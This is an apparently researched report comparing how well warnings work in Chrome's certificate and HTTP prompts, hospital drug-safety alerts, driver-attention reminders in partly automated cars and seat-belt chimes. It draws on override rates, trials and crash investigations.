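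### Where Chrome allows no override

Some certificate errors have no link to proceed. The owner of a site can declare in advance that browsers must accept only valid encrypted connections to it, and Chrome comes with a list of such sites. If the certificate fails on one of them, the user can't continue, so the override rate is zero and the protection doesn't wear off with repetition. However, a false alarm locks everyone out until somebody fixes the fault. This is tolerable for a large company that watches its certificates closely, but much less so for a neglected local government site.

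Whether users should be able to override a warning depends on more than how reliable the warning is. Malware warnings are almost always true, yet Chrome let people override them. Almuhimedi and colleagues give two reasons. If Chrome blocked the site completely, a determined user might switch off the whole protection service and stay unprotected afterwards, or might open the site in a browser that doesn't block it. Both reasons assume that the user can get around the block. A regulator can check whether that is true of another product before accepting the same reasons from its maker.

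### Asking before an unencrypted connection

Browsers show certificate warnings when an encrypted connection fails a check. For years, unencrypted connections were too common to interrupt with a warning. In 2016, just over half of the pages that Chrome loaded on desktop computers were encrypted. The Chromium Blog (2016) noted that users become blind to warnings that occur too often, and announced that Chrome would label unencrypted sites as insecure in stages.

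*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that encryption covered 95% to 99% of page loads by about 2020, up from 30% to 45% in 2015. After that the figure barely moved, and attackers could still exploit the remaining few per cent. The "Not Secure" label in the address bar did little to help. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) lists the label's weaknesses: people overlook it, it cannot appear on a page that instantly redirects to another, and it appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data.

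Since autumn 2026, Chrome has by default asked users for permission before it opens an unencrypted connection to a public site. Users can turn this confirmation off. Google first offered it as an optional setting in 2022, then turned it on earlier in 2026 for people who had chosen enhanced protection.

Chrome limits how often people see the warning in two ways. It remembers an approval for 15 days and renews it at each visit, so a regular visitor to a site may see the warning only once, as Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning* explains. It also doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page or a company's internal site. It is hard to get a valid certificate for these addresses, and an attacker would have to be on the same local network to exploit them.

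In the early rollout of Chrome's permission prompt for insecure sites, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no prompt in a given week and fewer than 1% saw three or more, according to Google figures quoted by Pogorelec (2026) in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*. The prompt was therefore rare, but the figures don't measure how many people turn back when they see it.

### How much of the success belongs to the warning

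The randomised experiment leaves little doubt that the design of certificate warnings caused the immediate change in behaviour, and the field figures are consistent with this. Overrides fell from 63 to 38 in every 100 warnings, a cut of 40%, before Chrome had any of the four repairs of 2017. Acer and colleagues later put adherence at about 70%, but by then browser makers had also changed how long browsers stored a user's decision. As the example of the nine visits shows, that can raise measured adherence even if nobody behaves differently.

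These experiments don't show whether the improvement would have lasted if the warnings had been more frequent, because none of them varied design and frequency together. The app-store study suggests that, regardless of button colour, a static warning shown several times a day would have lost much of its effect within weeks.

Most of the decline in unencrypted connections came from changes to the web around the user. The unencrypted share of page loads fell from between 55% and 70% to between 1% and 5%, a reduction of more than 90%, years before Chrome began asking everyone for permission to load unencrypted pages. Thompson and colleagues state that this level of encryption made it possible to consider the stronger measure of asking everyone.

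The warnings may have contributed to that by putting pressure on site owners, who lose visitors when a browser warns people away. Google's researchers hoped for this effect from the start, and before the 2026 change the company contacted the businesses responsible for the most unencrypted traffic. It is unclear how strong the pressure is. In a survey of 755 web developers that Acer and colleagues cite, two-thirds of those with invalid certificates had deployed them on purpose, some because they never expected the public to visit the site.

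Warnings can also become more frequent again. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use a type of signing key called ECDSA P-256, as part of the move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Sites that have not replaced the affected certificates by then will trigger a full-page warning. Many of their visitors will have used the site without trouble the day before, and people overrode malware warnings most often on familiar sites.

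## Drug-safety alerts in hospital prescribing

Doctors see far more warnings than web users do. The primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), typically received about 5,000 alerts and reminders a year, or roughly 20 per working day. Clinicians also differ from web users because they are trained to make the decisions that trigger the alerts, and because the patient bears the risk.

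### How the alerts work and why they multiplied

When a clinician orders a drug through a hospital's computer, the software checks the order against rules about the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies and the dose, and in some systems also age, pregnancy or kidney function. If a rule matches, an alert opens over the order. The clinician can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert, sometimes after picking a reason from a list. Most alerts therefore require only the clinician's own confirmation, but those known as hard stops usually require a pharmacist's approval before the order can go through unchanged.

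In 2009, the US federal government set aside $34 billion to promote health information technology, and this money helped to spread these systems. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), hospitals then adopted commercial systems without the improvements needed to fix their main limitations.

The rules that trigger alerts take little account of circumstances. A drug-interaction alert can appear when a doctor renews a prescription the patient has taken for years, or when one of the drugs is a skin cream. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) notes that allergy alerts often appear for reactions that were never life-threatening, or for drugs that only probably match the one in the patient's record. Early studies that measured alert frequency found between 11 and 36 alerts for every 100 orders.

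### How often clinicians override them

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) published the first systematic review of the subject, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*. They found 17 publications, nine with figures for drug alerts, and concluded that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of those alerts. Serious overdose alerts were an exception: clinicians in one British hospital overrode 27% of them.

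Later reviews found similar override rates. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reported rates of 46% to 96% across 23 studies. For drug interactions alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found a pooled rate of 90% across 16 studies. The newest review, by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found a pooled rate of 79.8% across 44 studies, but individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%, so the average is a poor guide to the rate at any particular hospital.

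Prescribers may respond less to alerts over time. In one Boston hospital that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, the override rate rose from about 50% to about 75% over five years. Prescribers may have become used to the alerts, but the hospital may also have added alerts that were less useful.

### When overriding is the right decision

A drug alert can be correct and still not worth acting on. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026), pharmacists judged separately whether an alert had fired as its rule intended and whether it raised a meaningful safety concern for that patient. Clinicians often have good reasons to override an alert. The patient may have tolerated the combination before, the clinician may plan to monitor the patient with blood tests, or there may be no better drug.

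In a study of primary care in Boston, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert. Across three studies, an adverse event occurred after 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of the studies also assessed whether the events were preventable. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. Even 0.8% is not negligible, because a clinician who overrides 1,000 alerts a year would see eight preventable events at that rate.

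Other studies are much less reassuring, and the type of alert matters a lot. The ranges below come from the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list.

| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---:|
| Recorded allergy | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 14–57% |

Doctors are usually right to override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, so those alerts are good candidates for cutting back. Overrides of kidney alerts look more worrying, at least in some hospitals. The figures for drug-interaction alerts are hard to interpret because two studies of intensive care units, both begun in the summer of 2016, judged 82% and 0% of overrides appropriate. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed, so the gap between the studies probably comes from differences in the alerts,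 the patients or the criteria.

O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranging from 3.2% to over 90%. Two hospitals could therefore have the same override rate but very different numbers of bad decisions. If each showed 1,000 alerts and clinicians overrode 800 of them, one hospital could have about 26 inappropriate overrides and the other more than 720.

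Measuring what happens to patients would be better, but few researchers have done it. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched for controlled studies from 1990 to 2024 and found eight, with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds of the intended prescribing behaviour, though the estimate only just reached statistical significance. They did not significantly reduce the adverse interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is compatible with either a substantial benefit or some harm.

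*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) is more favourable. Almost all of the 69 studies it reviewed found better prescribing, and most of those that looked at patient outcomes found a benefit. But it also covered alerts about laboratory results, doses and existing illnesses, so interaction alerts may be one of the weaker kinds.

### Overload or habituation?

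Hospital staff commonly blame overrides on "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least two explanations. One is overload, where clinicians have more information than they can sort in the time available, and much of it is useless. The other is habituation, where clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it. A hospital should remove useless alerts or lighten the work if overload is the cause, but changing an alert's appearance might help if the cause is habituation.

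Ancker and colleagues tested both against the records of the Institute for Family Health, a network of clinics for underserved patients in and around New York City. These were outpatient clinics, not hospital wards. The records covered 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners from January 2010 to June 2013. These clinicians received 326,203 interaction and allergy alerts and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests.

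The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so the rate could hardly fall further. The results are therefore clearer for the reminders, where the median clinician accepted 19%. The table compares clinicians above and below the median on each measure.

| Measure | Reminders accepted, clinicians above the median | Reminders accepted, clinicians below the median |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients per year | 20.7% | 21.7% |
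| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Patients' other illnesses | 18.9% | 23.5% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year | 17.0% | 25.4% |

Busier clinicians accepted reminders at about the same rate as other clinicians. After adjustment for other differences, the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Repeats made up 16.5% of reminders for a clinician at the lower quartile and 35.1% for one at the upper quartile, so by this estimate the second clinician's acceptance rate would be about a third lower.

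When the clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient within the year. Even when they had accepted the alert the first time, they overrode 58.4% of the repeats.

Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly introduced reminders to look for habituation, which should have produced high acceptance at first and then a decline. Only one reminder followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination in older patients, who are more likely to have had the injection elsewhere as the season goes on, which could also explain the decline. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

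These data favour overload over habituation, but only overload from repetition and the number of reminders, since the amount of work made no difference. A repeat usually adds no new information about the patient, so this looks a lot like learned distrust, though it could also be a sensible refusal to reconsider a settled question. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit overload, perhaps because their patients differed in some unmeasured way.

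The case against habituation is weaker, because it rests on only six reminders, none of them a drug alert. The clinicians were already dismissing thousands of similar boxes a year. If habituation carries over between look-alike messages, as it did in the Batman experiment, a new reminder would have drawn a low response from the start, with no early peak. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study compared clinicians without assigning them to different numbers of reminders, so it can't show that cutting the number would raise acceptance.

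Timing may also matter. The reminders generally appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment because they had opened the record to do something else.

The strongest sign that clinicians respond to an alert's content comes from *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which examined alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 96% of the alerts when the patient had not taken such a painkiller before, but only 40% when the patient had. Overall acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% in every year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend. Clinicians had little chance to tire of these alerts,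 since there were at most 612 in a year, but acceptance still held up better than it does for most warnings.

### A block that changed prescribing and delayed treatment

If clinicians override most alerts, one response is to make overriding harder. In a study published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin. Strom called the combination "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter," according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

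*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the experiment. Pharmacists were already telephoning clinicians who prescribed the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination. Strom's team randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all resident physicians, to either this usual practice or a near hard stop.

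The near hard stop was a window with the message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To get past it, a clinician had to either telephone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. For the control group, they counted the orders that would have set off the alert.

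| | Near hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinicians who triggered an alert, or would have | 55 | 45 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. The share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end. Even a message that blocked the order seems to have become less effective within half a year.

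The ten-minute measure could be wrong in either direction. A pharmacist's call might have persuaded a control clinician after the ten minutes were up, which would make the block look better than it was. But the alert also told anyone ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, after which the warfarin order would go through. Taken literally, the measure would count a clinician who did so at once and reordered warfarin as a failure. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 undesired responses in the block group were reorders of warfarin.

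The university's ethics board had at first questioned the trial because it was sure the block would work, which would make withholding it from the control group unethical. It approved the study on condition that the team check for harm every month. The checks found four patients in the block group who had not received a needed drug on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the delays serious enough that it stopped the trial in February 2007, about a month early.

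About one in 13 of the 52 patients with alerts in the block group had treatment delayed or missed. If the clinicians in that group had responded like those in the control group, there would have been about 85 fewer desired responses. Nobody knows how many cases of bleeding those 85 responses prevented, because the team did not review the records of patients who went on to receive both drugs. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

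This is still the best evidence on what a stronger block does, because it comes from a randomised trial in working hospitals. An unnecessary block can make a patient miss days of treatment, while an unnecessary ordinary alert takes a clinician a few seconds. The team had chosen an interaction widely accepted as dangerous, but some patients need both drugs, and the rule could recognise only one such case. After the trial the hospitals went back to telephone calls, and about 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason.

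### Ranking, pruning and filtering

Hospitals can reserve the strongest interruption for the most serious errors. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such a system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024, the system flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions at three levels.

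| What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (the message was for information) | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Revise the prescription or record a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The hospital did not assign the alert levels at random, so the kind of error may explain part of the difference. Doctors followed 68% of alerts about dose or frequency but only 1.7% of those about whether the drug suited the illness. The study also counted only whether prescriptions went out, so its results can't rule out delays like those in Philadelphia. Still, 42% of the alerts belonged to a level that stopped almost no prescriptions, and the hospital could probably show far fewer of them without losing much.

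Adherence can also improve when alerts increase, if the new alerts are correct and easy to act on. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists rewrote the dose rule for a children's nasal spray. Flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from 2–4 a month to 3,022 in May, and doctors withdrew or corrected 85% of those flagged over the year. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the system stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then fell to 33% by December. The December share was close to where the earlier trend would have led anyway, though that trend was based on only three months.

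Switching off low-value alerts lowers override rates less than one might expect. In a children's hospital that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Suppose pharmacists accept 7 out of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They now accept 7 out of 50, so the override rate falls to 86% even though no pharmacist has changed a decision. Pharmacists are interrupted less often, but a falling override rate doesn't show whether they pay more attention to the alerts that remain.

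A hospital that turns off a whole category of alerts loses the useful ones too. More selective methods use the patient's history. Ancker and colleagues suggest repeating an alert less often to the same clinician for the same patient. For allergy alerts, software can look for evidence that the patient has since taken the drug safely. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes a prototype, HELIOT, that combines such evidence with doctors' free-text notes about past reactions. HELIOT outperformed conventional rules, but the test used synthetic patients.

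*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware, a machine-learning system used at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. The alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. If the last figure is a rate per alert, which seems likely, the total number of changes fell by about 90%. The reduction in alerts would justify that loss only if most of the lost changes were unimportant.

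At two medical centres in Boston, the existing system would not have produced 68% of MedAware's alerts. Reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid. MedAware was therefore finding different errors, so a hospital that ran both systems would interrupt its doctors more often than before. To reduce the interruptions, the hospital would first have to find out which errors only the old rules catch, and then switch off at least some of those rules.

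## Attention reminders in partly automated cars

An attention reminder in a car is supposed to respond to whether the driver is paying attention, which no sensor can read, whereas a prescribing alert responds to an order that the software can read in full.

Attention reminders come with partial automation, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to supervise it and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Ford's BlueCruise all work this way. Engineers also call this Level 2 automation, after a scale from the standards body SAE International. Decades of research in several industries have found that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works.

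### How a car infers attention

The older method uses a torque sensor to detect small turning forces on the steering wheel, from which the software infers that the driver is holding it. The sensor may miss a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it, and it will register a nudge from a knee. Some cars instead have a touch sensor in the rim, which detects contact but not force. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

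A newer method uses a driver-facing camera to estimate the direction of the eyes and head. This measures attention more directly, but a person can look at the road while thinking about something else, and the software still needs a rule for how long a driver may look away.

Most systems start with a gentle reminder to avoid annoying or startling people, then escalate to sounds or vibrations because a driver looking away from the display won't see an icon. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) recorded the following sequence in Autopilot.

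| Stage | On the display | Sound | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reminder | Small grey hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a request to turn the wheel slightly | None | None |
| Escalation | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
| Further escalation | The light flashes faster still | Two short tones | None |
| Lockout | Large red hands and a notice that automatic steering is off for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down, then denies access to Autopilot until the next trip |

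The silent stage lasted up to about 15 seconds, but the timing varied with the driver's behaviour and the road. In three cases the sequence went straight from the silent reminder to the lockout.

### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers' responses to these reminders change with experience. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. After an hour and a half of training, the volunteers used the car as their own for a month while cameras recorded their hands, their eyes and the display. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, which predated the 2023 Autopilot recall and measured attention by steering torque alone.

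The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. They ended 98% of these at the silent stage. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

| Week | Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

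Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The escalation figure is based on few events, so the true fall could be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

The rise in initial reminders probably understates how much drivers' behavior changed. In the first week, 80% of reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect, compared with 43% in the fourth week. Multiplying the remaining shares by the weekly rates gives roughly 52 reminders per 1,000 miles with both hands off the wheel in the first week and 189 in the fourth. The estimate is rough because the video did not show the hands in nearly a fifth of cases, but it suggests that the rate of hands-off reminders more than tripled.

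Drivers also became less attentive to the road around the time of a reminder. Mueller and colleagues coded the video from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. For reminders that stayed at the silent stage, the share of that time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. The share spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as eating or handling a phone. Once a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

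Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before the silent reminder appeared but only 56% of the time while it was showing, because they had to look at the central display to read it. They could also clear it without looking at the road. Drivers ended two-thirds of the reminders by nudging the steering wheel, in 126 cases with a knee or another part of the body. They ended another 14% by turning a small scroll wheel on the steering wheel.

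### Learning to satisfy the sensor

The drivers did not respond more slowly or less often as the month went on, as they would have if they had habituated. When their hands were off the wheel, they took 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first and fourth weeks. The share of reminders they ended before any sound came on rose from 95% to 99%. By the usual measure, adherence was almost perfect and improving, even though the drivers spent more time looking elsewhere around the time of the reminder.

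A better explanation is that the drivers learned that the reminder required only a slight turn of the wheel, and they supplied it. They also seem to have learned how long they had before the sounds started, so they could do something else in the meantime. Earlier research had found that people develop a sense of the timing of such reminders after fairly brief exposure. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey blamed the training the system gives its users, saying that people who learn that attention means nudging the wheel will nudge the wheel.

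The study can't show how much of the change came from learning the timing of the reminders. The volunteers were also getting used to the car and may have come to trust Autopilot more, which would have made them look away more often with any kind of reminder or with none. The study had no comparison group without reminders, and the researchers measured attention only around the reminders, not over whole trips.

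Despite these numbers, Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating reminders change behaviour, both at the time and over the following weeks, and that robust safeguards could therefore teach safer habits. The drivers did replace long lapses of attention with shorter ones, which could be a real gain because the risk of a crash rises with the length of a lapse. But IIHS points out that short lapses may become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use. The study did not record crashes, so it does not show which effect is larger.

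The lockouts are harder to interpret. One driver had 12 of the 16, and three others had the rest. Lockouts became rarer over the month, and the driver with 12 grew quicker to respond, so Mueller and colleagues consider lockouts an effective deterrent for people prone to long lapses. However, this finding is largely about one person. Three of the four drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds, so they may not have understood the notice. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the sequence began. Those drivers may have been distracted, but a torque sensor could not distinguish them from attentive drivers with a light grip.

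Mueller and colleagues suggest starting the reminders sooner, escalating them faster and adapting them to each driver's record. A driver who has already triggered ten reminders on a trip might get less time before the eleventh escalates. These changes would shorten the gaps that drivers exploit, but in cars with a torque sensor they would also cause more false alarms for people who hold the wheel still.

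### New reminders, but no less distraction

The other IIHS study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 people who each borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system also used a torque sensor. During the project, Volvo dealers installed two software updates that the researchers had not asked for. The first improved the automatic steering, and the second, a year later, strengthened the reminders. The newer reminder added a picture of hands on a wheel, turned from amber to red and had tones that grew more urgent.

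The researchers split the drivers into three groups by the software they had. The table shows the share of highway driving time each group spent on distracting activities that used both eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or handling a phone.

| Software | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
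| Improved steering | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Improved steering and new reminders | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Drivers with the new reminders were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist on, the most of the three groups. These figures are no evidence that the update made drivers more attentive, but the groups differed in more than the software. The researchers had recruited frequent highway drivers for the group with the new reminders and changed the training to emphasise the system's benefits. The other groups used Pilot Assist very little, and the 24.7% in the second row comes from about 36 minutes of driving. Reagan and colleagues could not say whether any of the differences were due to the software.

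The results for hands-off driving differed slightly from those for distraction. With Pilot Assist on, no group had both hands off the wheel for more than about 6% of the time. In the second half of the month, the average hands-off spell lasted 11 seconds with the original software and 4 seconds with the new reminders. Volvo's representatives thought the updates should have had this effect. If they are right, the reminders changed what the sensor measured but not how distracted drivers were, since a driver can eat a sandwich with one hand and steer with the other. However, drivers in the middle group almost never let go of the wheel even with the old reminders, which is a reason not to read much into the difference.

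### What Ford's camera missed

If steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention, a camera should be a better one. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways and uses a camera on the steering column to check that they are watching the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, examines two crashes from early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit stationary cars at more than 70 miles per hour. Three people in the stationary cars died across the two crashes. According to the report, neither the drivers nor the Mustangs braked or steered away.

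BlueCruise gave its first alert after a driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver still didn't look up, it added more urgent sounds and a vibration, and finally braked. But the timer reset whenever the camera detected a glance at the windshield, even one of 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, watching the road 4% of the time without ever triggering an alert.

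The driver in the first crash, in San Antonio, was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he alternated between the car's central screen and the road, looking at the screen for 4 seconds in total and the road for 1. His longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds. The software classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It had given him alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he had evidently looked up enough to end them. The NTSB calculated that he spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

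In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver looking towards the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the impact. A single image from two seconds before it showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone there. The software consistently classified his gaze as directed at the windshield, because the system tracked his eyes but could not detect the phone in front of them.

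It is uncertain whether better monitoring would have saved anyone. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and going about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone. Ford's automatic emergency braking was not designed to cope reliably with a stationary car at that speed in the dark. The two fatal crashes show two ways a driver can pass the camera's check without watching the road, but they can't show how often the camera brings a driver's eyes back to the road in time.

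In letters of April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to change the alerts in its new vehicles, and asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to require the same of all new cars with partial automation:

- **Count short glances.** The system should warn about looks away from the road that add up over a longer period, as well as single long ones.
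- **Recognise a phone in the way.** It should distinguish a genuine look at the road from attention to an object in front of the driver.
- **Alert sooner and through more than one sense.** The timing of the first alert and of later ones should keep the eyes off the road as briefly as possible.

The first two requests are about what the system measures, and only the third is about the alert. None covers the cars Ford had already sold.

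The technology for at least part of this exists. Euro NCAP, a European safety rating programme for new cars, gives its top ratings only to cars whose monitoring meets stricter rules. These cars must alert a driver who looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver exceeded the ten-second total, so a car that met this rule would probably have warned him again, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds in between.

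### Seat-belt reminders

Seat-belt reminders are older and more successful than attention reminders. For *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock*, Kidd and Singer (2019) recruited drivers who had recently received a ticket for not wearing a seat belt and admitted they did not always wear one. Each of the 49 drivers spent a week with each of two vehicles. They report results for 81 drivers, including those from an earlier study.

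The comparison was a Chevrolet whose chime sounded only intermittently, for seven seconds at a time. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *seat belt reminders as effective as interlocks* (2019) gives the results for the alternatives:

| System | Increase in belt use over the intermittent chime |
|---|---:|
| Chime for 100 seconds (BMW) or until the driver buckles up (Subaru) | 30–34% |
| Interlock that holds the car to a low speed until the driver buckles up | 30–34% |
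| Interlock that blocks the gear shift | 16% |

These are relative increases, so a rise from 60% to 80% of driving time would count as an increase of about a third. Kidd had expected the interlocks to do better than any chime. His explanation was that a persistent chime is enough for the many people who forget the belt, while an interlock may still be necessary for the few who are really averse to wearing one. Each driver used each system for only a week, so the study doesn't show whether people eventually learn to tolerate the noise.

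A much harsher version had already failed politically. For the 1974 model year, US rules led manufacturers to fit new cars with an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. It could have protected almost everyone, but drivers hated it, and some disconnected it. Before the end of 1974, Congress barred the regulator from requiring interlocks or any belt buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds.

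The requirement for that reminder, a chime of four to eight seconds, dates from December 1974, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025). Congress repealed the eight-second cap in 2012. The 2025 rule requires a chime for both front seats that lasts at least 30 seconds when the car starts, and then sounds whenever the car is moving at 6 miles per hour or more with an occupied seat unbuckled. Manufacturers originally had until September 2026 to comply for the front seats. In April 2026, an interim rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026), postponed this to 1 September 2028 because manufacturers said they needed more time to redesign and test their systems.

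Most manufacturers acted before the law required it, and by the 2022 model year about 93% of new vehicles had a front-seat chime that lasted at least 90 seconds. These long chimes probably explain much of the gap between two estimates of the benefit. IIHS researchers calculated that raising belt use by 34% in every vehicle on US roads would save 1,489 lives a year, whereas NHTSA expects the new front-seat requirement to save 22. The larger estimate is the gain from replacing a minimal chime with a persistent one, while the smaller is mostly the gain from extending chimes that are already long.

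### Does the right sensor explain the difference?

One explanation for the success of belt reminders is that the sensor measures almost exactly the behaviour the regulator wants. A switch in the buckle detects whether the belt is fastened, and the easiest way to stop the noise is to fasten it. With Autopilot, the easiest way to stop the reminder was to nudge the wheel, which a driver could do while looking at a phone. People can also silence the belt reminder by fastening the belt behind their backs, but this takes more effort than wearing it properly and gains them little.

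The limited evidence above fits this explanation. In all three cars, drivers did little more than the sensor required. They turned the wheel for Tesla's sensor and kept a hand on it for Volvo's, and one driver in San Antonio glanced at the windshield for Ford's camera.

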